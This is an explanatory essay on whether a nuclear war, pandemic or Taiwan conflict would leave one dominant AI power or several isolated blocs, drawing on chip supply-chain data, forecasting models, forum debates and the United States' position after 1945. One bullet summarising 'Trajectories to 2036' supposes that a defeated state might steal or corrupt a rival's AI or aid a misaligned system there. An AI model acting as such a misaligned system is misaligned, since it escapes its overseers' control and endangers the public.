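# Whether a global catastrophe would leave one AI power or several separate ones

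## The question and the terms it needs

A large nuclear war, a severe pandemic or some other worldwide disaster could happen while states and companies are still developing advanced AI. It would change who is left to finish the work, and it might also change how much the survivors interact.

Suppose a nuclear war ruins cities, ports and power grids across several major economies but spares one AI power. Its data centers and engineers keep working while its former rivals spend a decade restoring food and electricity. The United States was in a roughly similar position in 1945. Now suppose instead that a war damages everyone, and that afterwards North America, East Asia and Europe stop trading with each other and their scientists stop reading each other's papers. Each region builds its own chip plants and trains its own models.

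Hardly anyone has asked directly which of these worlds a catastrophe would be more likely to produce, or which would be less dangerous. Most of the relevant evidence comes from work done for other reasons.

### Catastrophes, the AI transition and two outcomes

A global catastrophe is an event that kills or impoverishes people on a world scale without ending humanity. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) separates such events from extinction because the long-run result depends on how the survivors fare and what they rebuild. The paper also distinguishes nuclear wars, which would probably destroy urban areas in the countries under attack, from pandemics, which leave buildings and machines standing. This matters for AI because a war can destroy a chip plant, while a pandemic leaves the plant without the people who know how to run it, perhaps only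 for a time.

The AI transition is the period in which AI takes over most of the work people do now, including research. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, models an economy at the end of that period, when artificial general intelligence (AGI) can replace human labor in any task. If a catastrophe comes late in the transition, a power that keeps its AI systems running also keeps much of its research force.

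In a unipolar outcome, one state or coalition is so far ahead in AI that no rival can catch up or resist it for roughly the rest of the transition. That power may act as a hegemon, a state strong enough to set and enforce rules for most others, or it may leave the rest alone. In a fragmented outcome, several blocs each build AI separately, with little trade, shared research or contact between them. Each bloc is then close to autarky, meaning that its economy relies on its own production.

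### How many powers, and how closely connected

Writers on AI tend to call any world with more than one strong developer "multipolar", but the term covers different situations. Takahashi's *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) uses it for a future in which treaties, politics or the interaction of AI systems keep any one system from total control. *The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, uses it for states that align less clearly with either the United States or China. Neither usage specifies whether the powers buy each other's chips or read each other's research. The table separates the number of powers from the contact between them.

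| Who can build advanced AI | Trade, shared research and regular contact | Little trade or contact |
|---|---|---|
| One power | Unipolar outcome: the leader sells AI and machinery to the rest, probably on its own terms | Unipolar outcome: the leader keeps its AI at home and the others are too weak to follow |
| Several powers | Connected rivalry, as between the United States and China today | Fragmented outcome |
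| Several powers, all set back in similar proportion | Symmetric damage: today's rivalry at a slower pace, with the same ranking | Fragmented outcome, with every bloc poorer |

Rival powers can still be connected. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but chips still get through. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power into China by the end of 2025 (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a unit of measure). The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Trained models cross the border even more easily. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the Chinese firm Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and then posted the weights, the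 numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to use.

On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and the gap stayed between four and fourteen months. Journalists disagree about where it is heading. The Associated Press, in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), reported in September that China was closing it. Two months later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Nine months is still within the earlier range, so even the more pessimistic article describes two close rivals.

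Symmetric damage, the third possibility, shrinks all the leading powers by similar proportions, so their ranking stays the same. If a leader has twice its follower's output and both lose two thirds, the leader still has twice as much. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to peacetime, arguing that if the United States came to hold more than half of world output and then abruptly stopped trading, every country's output might fall threefold in the short term, but the United States would keep its share.

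A catastrophe that shrank both economies by the same proportion could still lengthen the leader's head start. Forethought illustrates ever-accelerating growth with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, k is a constant and t is time. Output becomes infinite at t = 1/(kY₀), which would not happen in a real economy, but the date is a usable marker for explosive growth. If the leader is ten years from that date and the follower is twelve, cutting both economies to a third of their size moves the dates to thirty and thirty-six years away, so the head start grows from two years to six. This is an inference from the equation, which in this form leaves out trade and copying. If the follower could copy the leader, the longer gap would also give it more time to learn.

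### Compute, from chip design to trained model

Compute means the chips, data centers and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* divides chip production into design, fabrication and packaging. Companies such as Nvidia and Google design the chips, and nearly all of them use one manufacturer, TSMC, whose plants are mostly in Taiwan. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. Three firms make most of the fast memory that sits beside each processor, and TSMC joins the parts into a finished package. Other firms mount the packages in servers and fill data centers with them. At full load one chip draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven. To train a model, a developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through thousands of these chips for weeks, adjusting the model's weights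 until it performs well. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, training xAI's Grok 4 on a 2024 iPad Pro would take several hundred thousand years.

Training an AI model produces a file of weights. Anyone who obtains a copy of the file and has enough suitable chips can run the model, but nobody can copy a chip plant the way they can copy a file.

Some steps in the chain are chokepoints, which only one or a few suppliers can perform. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured the concentration of each step by summing the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares, so that a single supplier scores 10,000 and ten equal ones score 1,000. Usage of leading AI models scores about 1,150, advanced packaging 8,100, and the most advanced chip-printing machines 10,000. Akimitsu finds that a higher price for one of these inputs would barely raise the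 cost of the final product, because each is a small part of that cost. The danger is that a catastrophe could destroy a supplier and stop everyone who depends on it. Damage in a single place could therefore set back all the leading powers together.

Existing chips would keep working after the supply of new ones ended. Epoch AI found that a leading chip stays in use for training frontier models for a median of 3.9 years after its release. That turnover happens because newer chips replace older ones. If only one bloc lost access to new chips, it would fall behind within a few years, but if production stopped everywhere, the existing chips would remain the best available.

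### When a lead is decisive, and whether it lasts

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology or other resources large enough to permit complete domination of the world. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the holder must be able to keep getting its way indefinitely, through every lever of power, though it calls the technical possibility deeply uncertain. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale adds that the actor must have both the ability and, plausibly, the political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing its own work, because a weapon a government would never use hardly counts. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a state with such an advantage could turn international relations from anarchy, in which no authority stands above states,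 into hierarchy.

A catastrophe can put one power ahead in AI by ruining its rivals, even if the leader makes no progress, and this complicates the test. A ruined country may still have missile submarines. Pimpale points out that no advantage is decisive while the other side can retaliate, would retaliate, and would do damage that the attacker cares about. A spared power could therefore be many years ahead in AI and still lack a decisive strategic advantage. Whether the outcome counted as unipolar would then depend on whether the ruined country could use its missiles to hold back the leader's AI program.

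An early lead may widen if AI lets output buy more labor, which makes more output, because larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones. Forethought concludes that a country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output for this to work, since otherwise the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter, or more than half together with its allies. Takahashi describes another way to get a lasting lead, a "frozen accident", in which an actor gains a temporary edge in resources by luck and makes it permanent before others can catch up. For example, a war might happen to miss one country's data centers.

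Sytsma's simulations are the most detailed attempt to separate leads that last from leads that fade. They model a leading bloc and a following bloc, which differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and the hardware they have to run it. Each gap can widen the others. The blocs returned to parity in about 20 percent of runs. A longer head start hardly changed that share, but it increased the winners' margins. When capital moved quickly, the leader reached a hundredfold income advantage within twenty years in 46 percent of runs with a three-month head start and 62 percent with a two-year head start.

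These figures are shares of runs, not forecasts, and they depend a good deal on the chosen inputs. One input determines whether a technology gap widens by itself. Sytsma drew it evenly from a range of −0.3 to 0.5, so about five runs in eight began with a self-widening gap. The definition of a decisive economic advantage also excludes large outside shocks such as a global catastrophe, which could end a lead as easily as create one.

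Other writers expect rivals to catch up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that present cybersecurity cannot stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights, and that a country afraid of falling behind may resort to sabotage or even missile strikes. It also argues that AI that would overwhelm a rival with today's systems may not overwhelm one whose systems are only slightly behind. Forethought adds that competitors can take apart and copy products that leave the country. Pimpale expects AI to improve over months or years instead of days, which would let several projects advance together.

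Nearly all of these forces require a rival that is intact and in contact with the leader. A country without working data centers can do little with stolen weights, and a bloc that receives no foreign machines can't take them apart to learn how they work. So it seems that a catastrophe that creates a lead may also protect it. A split into several powers may not last either. In Forethought's simplest case, with no trade and no copying, the largest economy pulls away from the others. By that logic, three isolated blocs could end up as one major power and two that have fallen behind.

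### What depends on the outcome, and what counts as evidence

Much of the danger from AI is a common hazard, meaning a risk of disaster that one developer creates and all developers bear. Whether a catastrophe left one AI power or several would affect that hazard through racing, verification and standards.

Racing means building AI faster at the expense of caution. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a state's choice to race as depending on how far it is ahead of or behind its rival. When the two are nearly level, fear of losing the race can outweigh fear of a disaster that would ruin both. An unchallenged leader would have less to fear, while isolated blocs might have to guess how close their rivals were.

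Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes tracking every relevant chip from the factory to the data center, which works because so few firms can make these chips. The scheme would lose that basis if each bloc had built its own chip industry.

Someone has to write common safety standards, and others need a reason to adopt them. A hegemon might impose its own standards, good or bad. *The Closing Window* predicts that agreement among several powers will get harder as the number of developers grows, and warns that a prolonged conflict could make coordination impossible while pushing each side to build faster.

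Baum and colleagues concede that catastrophes without precedent are hard to assess, and no single kind of evidence covers the whole chain from disaster to AI policy:

- History records what states did after real wars and depressions. The cases are few, and none of those states had advanced AI within reach.
- Damage models estimate which countries a war or pandemic would hit hardest, but not what the survivors would choose to rebuild.
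- Data on chips and computing show who depends on whom now. How quickly a region could learn to do without its suppliers is a separate matter.
- Formal models and experiments work out what follows from stated assumptions or artificial settings, and leave open whether real governments would fit them.
- Published arguments can identify a mechanism that nobody has tested. They cannot establish how often it would operate.

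## What has been argued about catastrophe and the AI race

Most writing on this question is in essays and forum threads, often in a few paragraphs of a piece about something else. In one online exchange about nuclear war, a participant suggested that power would pass to the countries that had stayed out of the fighting. Another thought this idea worth pursuing and wondered whether future technologies would then come from Australia instead of today's major powers. The participants did not settle the question.

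The suggestion that power would pass to bystanders is plausible for food, ports and working governments, but a lead in AI is harder to take over. A country can sit out a war and still lose its supply of AI chips if the fighting stops production in Taiwan. There would probably also be several bystanders. If Australia, Brazil and South Africa all came through intact, power would move to middling countries, none of them obviously able to dominate the others. Power passing to bystanders would leave a single AI power only if one of them was already a leading AI developer.

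### From catastrophe to war to a faster race

Brian Tomasik gave the fullest account of how a disaster might change the race itself, in Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013). He wanted to know whether disasters short of extinction would lead to more suffering in the far future, and he thought this depended largely on whether rival groups could compromise over AGI. His argument has four steps:

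1. Most catastrophes would do enormous damage without ending humanity. In a 2008 survey that Tomasik cites, the median respondent thought nuclear wars thirty times likelier to kill a million people than to cause extinction.
2. Damage on that scale dislocates societies and makes further war more likely.
3. War makes states spend heavily on new technology, accept more danger in order to have it first, and distrust each other too much to cooperate.
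4. States in that position would build whatever AGI they could get to work, instead of building one carefully to serve many groups' values. Tomasik guessed that a racing future could be worse than a cautious one by anything from 10 to 1,000 percent.

His best evidence concerns the effect of war on technology and comes from nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project employed more than 130,000 people and cost about $26 billion in 2013 dollars. India's bomb program followed its conflict with China, and Pakistan's followed the harsh terms it had to accept after its 1971 war with India. But all these states still had money and scientists when they started. The list of racers leaves out Germany and Japan, which did not build a bomb after their heavy defeat in 1945.

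The claim that dislocation leads to war has much less support. Tomasik says only that all these disasters seem likely to raise the chance of fighting, and that someone should work out which ones matter most. Whether dislocation leads to war may depend on preparation. One forum contributor expects that in a nuclear winter, when soot in the atmosphere ruins harvests, countries would by default ban trade and fight over food, but would be more likely to cooperate if they knew everyone could be fed.

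McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar conclusion without arguing that a disaster would lead to war. A war between major powers, or even worse relations between them, could make coordination much harder and increase technological competition, which could make AI more dangerous.

Neither writer asks how many states could still build AGI after the disaster, though the argument depends on the answer. If only one could, it would have no one to race against. Tomasik's argument fits best where the disaster damages states about equally, or where several hostile blocs survive with enough industry to threaten each other.

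Tomasik also considered how a catastrophe might help. A shared enemy can unite rivals, as in the 1954 Robbers Cave study, where two hostile groups of boys at a summer camp came together once they faced a problem neither could solve alone. Governments founded the United Nations after the Second World War partly in this spirit. But he called the idea extremely speculative and thought wars more often lead to further wars, as the First World War led to the Second.

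The other possible benefit is that a poorer world would develop AI later and might think harder about the risks first. McAleese roughly guesses that each year of research on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) might cut the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by about one percentage point. At that rate, a ten-year delay would be very valuable if alignment researchers kept working, but after a nuclear war many of them would be dead or busy with something more urgent. Tomasik himself thought delay could either help or harm, since a poorer world would also be more hostile and less able to monitor new technology.

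In 2015 he added a note withdrawing part of his conclusion. He no longer thought that preventing catastrophes was plausibly good by the standards of someone who cares only about reducing suffering, because some catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics, might cause extinction after all. He changed his view of what to work on, but not his argument about war and racing.

### Whether open societies would lose ground

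Nick Beckstead was more concerned with which kind of government would gain power. In GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks*, written in 2015, he considered disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people. If one of them did the most damage to the places with the strongest science and the most open politics, authoritarian states would become relatively more powerful, and one might end up with the kind of influence the United States has now. He thought a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would be much more dangerous if it were built under such a regime by "less capable and thoughtful scientists in a violence-prone world".

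Beckstead relied partly on the lack of precedent. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza each killed roughly 5 percent of the world's population or less. The Black Death killed a far larger share, but it came centuries before the rapid progress that he feared losing. A reader, Colin Rust, pointed out that historians usually credit the Black Death with raising wages and weakening serfdom in western Europe. Beckstead allowed that it might have promoted social progress, but answered that a modern economy might respond differently. That seems fair, but if old disasters are a poor guide to new ones, they also can't show that open societies would lose, which was his worry.

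Ten years later, MacAskill (2025) reached a similar view in *Better Futures*. He expects a catastrophe that kills billions to have two lasting effects. It might destroy existing democracies, which he thinks are more common today than they would be in most reruns of history. He also expects the surviving culture to be less cooperative, less trusting and less open to new moral ideas, but gives no data for this cultural effect.

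If he is right about trust, survivors would find it harder to reopen trade and share research, which would make the fragmented outcome more likely. Beckstead's scenario, in which an authoritarian power succeeds the United States, would be closer to a unipolar outcome.

Beckstead and MacAskill both doubted that a disaster would frighten people into behaving better. Beckstead argued that people learn narrow lessons from disasters, giving the example of the 1918 influenza, which is cited in arguments for pandemic preparation but did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. Another reader, Soeren Mindermann, objected that a disaster caused by a failure to coordinate might teach coordination in general. Beckstead replied that coordination failures had probably helped cause many wars, which had done little to prepare anyone for climate change. MacAskill notes that the world is not much readier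 for another pandemic after COVID-19, and that confidence in vaccines seems to have fallen.

The main reply is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* (OscarD, 2026). OscarD imagines a scenario in which the country trailing in AI starts a war out of fear, the war turns nuclear, and the resulting nuclear winter cuts the world's population to below a billion.

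OscarD's strongest objection is that Russia and China would suffer terribly too, not only the United States and Europe. The places likely to do best are Australia, New Zealand, southern South America and possibly South Africa, which are unusually democratic. OscarD also expects memories of democracy to last if rebuilding takes decades or a few centuries, and thinks countries with inclusive governments would grow faster and so come to dominate the world. Communities that cooperate should survive better over several years, though ruthless people might do well in the first months by looting.

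OscarD acknowledges that the post's geographic claims come partly from asking language models, with support from one study of island nations. To estimate how easily democracy arises, OscarD had the AI model Claude list 74 major civilizations and score each one, then checked the borderline cases by hand. This produced about four independent origins, in Greece, India, Tlaxcala (in what is now Mexico) and among the Iroquois. OscarD calls this weak evidence and still expects a recovered world to be somewhat less democratic than today's. OscarD's main aim is to show that Beckstead and MacAskill were too confident.

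It probably succeeds at that for anyone who accepts the premise of near-total collapse, but it is less relevant to who would lead in AI.

The southern democracies are small and far from the chip supply chain, and a recovery lasting generations would probably interrupt the AI transition altogether. If a smaller war left the United States or China able to go on training models, New Zealand's form of government would matter very little. Denkenberger, a commenter on the post, raised the related concern that even a temporary turn towards worse values could do permanent harm if people built AGI during it. *Why I'm less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand* also finds technological and economic recovery fairly likely in many scenarios, but political recovery much harder to predict.

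In OscarD's scenario, many isolated communities survive, and one or a few of them industrialize first and spread across the world. This suggests that the world would be fragmented at first and then, perhaps a century later, close to unipolar.

### China as the surviving great power

Another argument on the Effective Altruism Forum concerns a country that already builds leading AI and stays out of a nuclear war. If the United States fought such a war and China did not, China could become the sole hegemon. Its government might then use AI to make its rule permanent, which writers on the subject call lock-in. The argument applies even without an extreme nuclear winter, as long as the war ruins some great powers and spares another.

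A commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* objected that the United States might attack China to avoid giving up its position, that hardly anyone has studied how much it would matter if powerful AI came from China instead of the West, and that nobody knows how likely lock-in is. The commenter would not be surprised if the chance of nuclear war causing an AI lock-in this century was below one in 100 million. A defender of the original argument agreed that journals had published little on AI built by dictatorships, but did not consider lock-in a remote possibility.

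The figure of one in 100 million is hard to defend. If the chance of a suitable nuclear war this century is only one in a thousand, the chance of lock-in after such a war would have to be below one in 100,000. That is a very confident claim about something the same writer calls poorly researched.

The point about attacking China is better, and it applies to any bystander. A government that expects to lose a nuclear war has a motive to attack whichever country would take over its position, so the combatants might deliberately damage all the powers about equally. A pandemic involves no such motive and could spare one power by luck.

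### Wars between the United States and China

*Trajectories to 2036* comes closest to asking the question directly. It imagines a world with two relevant powers, the United States and China, in which human-level AI arrives around 2036, and it traces what a major war between them could lead to:

- One country is so devastated that it gives up the race and lets the other control AI. Germany and Japan accepted a lesser military role after 1945, but Russia never really accepted second-class status after the Cold War.
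- The loser keeps enough industry to bide its time. It tries to steal or corrupt the winner's AI, and might even help a misaligned system inside the winner's country.
- The war wears away the leader's advantage, and both countries deploy AI of similar ability.
- Nobody wins, and the conflict freezes or keeps recurring without either side reaching human-level AI in the period.
- The war persuades both governments to develop AI together, in what the post calls an "AI condominium".

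According to the post, careful alignment work would have its best chance under joint development, or perhaps where one country leads and the other has stopped competing. Such work takes time and money, which rivals under pressure would be reluctant to spend. By this reasoning, a clear winner is safer than two equals, provided the loser has really given up, because a loser waiting to compete again would keep the winner in a hurry.

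A war could also start for reasons unrelated to AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that China might move against Taiwan before either government takes AGI seriously. When the post appeared, traders on the prediction site Manifold put the chance of an invasion at about 22 percent by the end of 2027 and 37 percent before 2030.

The author expects such a war to slow AI everywhere, though estimates of the delay vary widely, and is unsure which country would gain an advantage. Both the United States and China rely heavily on Taiwanese chips. Chinese chip plants would probably keep running unless bombed, but they are not yet very competitive. The United States would stop selling chips to China and could still use TSMC's plant in Arizona and whatever Intel managed to produce. The balance would then depend on which country expanded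 its own production faster. If each side disabled the other's plants, the United States might have the advantage because of its larger stock of existing chips. A negotiated settlement could instead favor China, which might gain better access to Taiwanese chips or ASML's machines, especially if the American government saw little value in them.

A commenter worried that the two sides might end up with roughly equal compute. A developer with a comfortable lead can stop without falling behind if it finds that its AI is misaligned, but neither side could do so if their compute were equal.

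*AI 2027 versus World War 2027* instead describes a scenario in which China takes Taiwan, economic warfare ends the American AI boom, and China leads the world in AI by 2030 or earlier. One commenter again expected the two countries to have roughly equal compute. Another thought that a halt in trade, or attacks on power grids, would delay both countries considerably.

People discussing much the same war expect an American lead, a Chinese lead, a tie or a setback for both. They disagree mostly about which chip plants would survive and how fast others could replace them. Unless a settlement reopened the chip trade, any of these results would leave the United States and China building AI with less contact than they have now, which would bring the world closer to having several separate AI powers.

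### Probabilities

One forum writer estimates a two-in-three chance that the leading AI project tries for a unipolar outcome, in which one nation uses a decisive strategic advantage to control the future, and a one-in-three chance of an attempt at a multipolar outcome, in which no nation gains such an advantage this century. The writer gives a unipolar attempt a one-in-four chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, because secrecy and haste leave little room for safety work, and a multipolar attempt a three-in-four chance. Together, these estimates imply about a 17 percent chance of a unipolar outcome, 25 percent of a multipolar one and 58 percent of an existential catastrophe.

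These figures are not conditional on a nuclear war or pandemic. The writer mentions nuclear war only to say that it might set civilization back by decades or centuries, after which civilization would probably face a similar choice. This assumes the war would leave the odds much the same, which the other writers dispute. The multipolar figure also combines outcomes where the powers trade with each other and outcomes where they don't.

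*Trajectories to 2036* gives no probabilities because its author could not think of a rigorous way to produce them. *Odds of recovering values after collapse* asks readers to estimate whether values would be worse, similar or better after a collapse. But no forecasting question or survey appears to ask how many AI powers a global catastrophe would leave. A useful question would have to specify the disaster, since a war over Taiwan, a nuclear exchange and a pandemic would each damage different countries and parts of the chip supply chain.

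## The United States after 1945: one undamaged power

The end of the Second World War is the nearest precedent for a catastrophe that leaves one undamaged leader. In 1945 the United States had the world's largest economy, almost no war damage at home and the only atomic bombs. Four years later the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, although its economy was only about a third as large as America's. The American economic lead lasted for decades longer.

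### Half of the world's goods

Many writers say that the United States made half of the world's goods in 1945. *US Militarization and GDP* (2013), a blog post, quotes one version of this claim from McNally's book *Global Slump*. According to McNally, the American economy was half the size of the European, Japanese and Soviet economies combined in 1939, but by the end of the war it was larger than all of them combined, and American factories accounted for half of world manufacturing.

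*The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) collects each great power's yearly output, in dollars adjusted for price differences between countries and over time.

| Country | GDP in 1938 ($ billion) | GDP in 1945 ($ billion) | Change | Physical assets destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 800 | 1,474 | +84% | None |
| United Kingdom | 284 | 331 | +17% | 5% |
| Soviet Union | 359 | 343 | −4% | 25% |
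| Germany | 351 | 310 | −12% | 17% of industry |
| Japan | 169 | 144 | −15% | 25% (34% of industry) |
| Italy | 141 | 92 | −35% | 10% of industry |
| France | 186 | 101 | −46% | No figure |

The 1945 totals for Germany and Japan include months of war production, so they understate the collapse in output. Germany's total for 1944 was $437 billion.

With Austria included, the American share of the great powers' output rose from 35 percent in 1938 to 52 percent in 1945. That roughly matches McNally's comparison, but a comparison of the great powers leaves out most of the world. The other great powers produced $1,333 billion in 1945. The United States would have had half of world output only if all the remaining countries, including China, India and Canada, had together produced no more than $141 billion. The independent states of Central and South America alone had produced $250 billion in 1938.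 Adding Harrison's prewar figures for the remaining countries puts the American share at about a third. This estimate is rough because some of those countries grew during the war and others were in ruins by its end.

Harrison relied mainly on the work of Angus Maddison, an economist who reconstructed output for most of the world over long periods. *Angus Maddison statistics of the ten largest economies by GDP (PPP)* lists American output in 1950 as $1.456 trillion, about 27 percent of Maddison's world total of about $5.3 trillion. American output was almost the same as in 1945, so the country's share fell because others recovered. Macroscan's *A Long View of Global GDP Growth* (2008), which also uses Maddison's data, gives all the developed countries together 57 percent of world output in 1950. If the United States had produced half of it, only 7 percent would have been left for Western Europe,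 Japan, Canada and Australia.

These numbers are less exact than they look. Maddison (2003), in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, notes that only ten countries had official estimates of national income before the Second World War, and that they had no common rules for making them. Later scholars worked out most of the early figures.

World Bank data give a higher American share. The Dupuy Institute's *U.S. versus The World (GDP)* (2018) uses them to show a fall from 40 percent in 1960 to 24 percent in 2018. The World Bank converts each country's output at market exchange rates, which puts a low value on cheap food and services in poor countries. Its data are a good guide to what Americans could buy or lend abroad, but Maddison's figures are better for comparing how much each country produced.

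Neither series separates manufacturing from farming and services, so neither can confirm or refute the claim about factories. That claim is plausible for a year or two around 1945, when much of the world's industry was in ruins and most people in Asia farmed, but it is wrong for output as a whole. The American lead was even larger in finance, since the United States held roughly two thirds of the world's official gold reserves.

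### How the war produced the lead

The main American factories were beyond the range of German and Japanese bombers. War orders put idle plants and workers to use. Harrison points out that the United States, still in the Depression, had far more unused capacity in 1938 than the other powers. Military spending rose from 1 percent of national income in 1939 to 42 percent in 1943. From 1942 to 1944 the country built 153,000 combat aircraft, against 115,000 for Germany, Italy and Japan together.

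Many economists have assumed that this mobilization also made American industry more productive after the war. The economist Field disagrees, because the country never again needed that mix of ships, aircraft and munitions. He finds that manufacturers got less output from a given amount of labor and equipment in 1948 than in 1941. If he is right, the wartime boom came mostly from using capacity that already existed. An AI power whose chip plants and data centers were already running near their limits could not repeat that boom. A catastrophe would then raise its share of the world's compute mainly by destroying other countries' compute.

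The allies also came to depend on the United States. Britain and the Soviet Union fought partly with American equipment and food, supplied under the Lend-Lease program. When it ended in 1945, Britain had to negotiate a $3.75 billion loan from the United States to pay for imports.

Research on other wars suggests that distance matters. In *The Price of War*, Federle, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied 60 countries over 150 years and found that a war of average intensity is associated with a fall of nearly 10 percent in output where it is fought. Neighbors and trading partners also suffer. In earlier work, Federle and colleagues found that distant countries saw little effect or a slight gain. For AI, though, distance would not protect the United States from losing Taiwanese chips.

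### Four years of atomic monopoly

The United States had very few bombs for most of its nuclear monopoly. The official count comes from the US Department of Energy, and the government did not release the figures for 1946 to 1961 until 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013). Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures. The Soviet figures below come from CNDP's *GLOBAL NUCLEAR STOCKPILES, 1945-2009*.

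| Year | US weapons, official count | US weapons, Gartner | Official total yield (megatons) | Soviet weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 9.53 | 5 |

On either count, the arsenal became large only at the end of the American monopoly. In the spring of 1948 American scientists tested a new kind of bomb core that gave 75 percent more explosive power from the same amount of material. Mass production of bombs began in March 1949, five months before the Soviet test.

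The Soviet Union had started its own program during the war, and Stalin gave it the highest priority after Hiroshima. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos as part of the British team, passed Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, also passed on information about the bomb. The first Soviet bomb closely followed the American design. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet program a year or two.

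Some of the help was public. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, which described in general terms how the Manhattan Project had made the material for its bombs. But Soviet engineers still had to find uranium, some of it in occupied Germany, and then build reactors to make plutonium and a chemical plant to separate it. This work probably affected the date of the test more than any gap in their knowledge of the design.

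American officials overestimated how long the Soviet Union would need to build an atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought it might take as long as twenty years. In July 1949 American intelligence still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one on August 29, 1949.

Britain's case was different because Britain was an ally and depended on American money. British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, and the two governments had agreed during the war to go on cooperating. In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, which made it illegal to share most atomic information with any foreign country. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build a bomb anyway. They wanted protection that did not depend on the United States, and they wanted Britain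 to remain a great power. Britain tested its first bomb off the coast of Australia in October 1952.

Within about seven years there were three nuclear powers, one of them a close ally that the United States had cut off from its research. American economic dominance did not prevent either of the other two programs.

### The argument for preventive war

Some Americans and Europeans wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly before it ended. They argued that the Soviet Union would eventually have bombs too, that a war between the two countries was likely, and that it would be far less terrible if only one side had atomic weapons. Groves wrote in a January 1946 memorandum that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy the capacity to make atomic weapons in any country it did not fully trust. The mathematician John von Neumann also favored striking early.

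The philosopher Bertrand Russell instead wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy, which the American government had offered in the Baruch Plan of 1946. Russell thought the Soviet government would probably give way. If it did not, he preferred a war in the late 1940s to a later one in which both sides had the bomb.

For most of the period the United States could not have won such a war quickly. With thirteen bombs in 1947, or even thirty-two, it could not have destroyed Soviet industry, and it did not know where all the important targets were. It had also cut its armed forces from 11.4 million people in 1945, by Harrison's count, to about 1.5 million in 1948. The Soviet army might have answered an atomic attack by occupying Western Europe.

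By 1949 the United States had more bombs, but they were not expected to force a Soviet surrender on their own. That May, a military committee led by General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by only 30 to 40 percent. Even after a successful attack, the United States would have had to occupy a vast country or attack again whenever the Soviets resumed work on a bomb.

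Moral objections also counted against a preventive attack. NSC 68, a policy paper written for President Truman in April 1950, rejected such an attack partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. That summer Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, called for a war to compel peace in a speech that the administration disowned. The air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week. Truman said in a radio address that the country did not believe in preventive war.

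The United States probably never had a decisive strategic advantage by Pimpale's test of ability and political will. Its ability was weakest when its nuclear monopoly was most secure. By the time the United States had hundreds of bombs, the Soviet Union had a few.

### How quickly defeated countries recover

*The Costs of Major Wars* (Organski and Kugler, 1977) follows 32 cases over time to compare how major wars affected the power of winners, losers and neutrals. War had little lasting effect on winners and neutrals. Losers fell behind at first, but the effect of defeat disappeared after 15 to 20 years, a pattern Organski and Kugler called the phoenix factor.

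By Harrison's figures, German output per head fell from 84 percent of the American level in 1938 to 45 percent in 1950, then recovered to 79 percent by 1973. Over the same years, Japan's fell from 38 to 20 percent, then rose to 66 percent. Wartime investment had replaced much of the industrial equipment that bombing destroyed, and both countries ended the war with more machine tools than they had before it. The Soviet Union was on the winning side but lost a quarter of its physical wealth, and its output per head stayed at about a third of the American level.

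Later studies suggest that mostly rich countries recover this way. Kugler, Kook Kang and colleagues (2013), in *Demographic and Economic Consequences of Conflict*, examined the most severe wars after 1920. The most developed countries recovered from immense destruction within a generation. Less developed countries recovered only partly, and the poorest fell into lasting poverty. Foreign aid made little difference to the recovery of the most developed countries.

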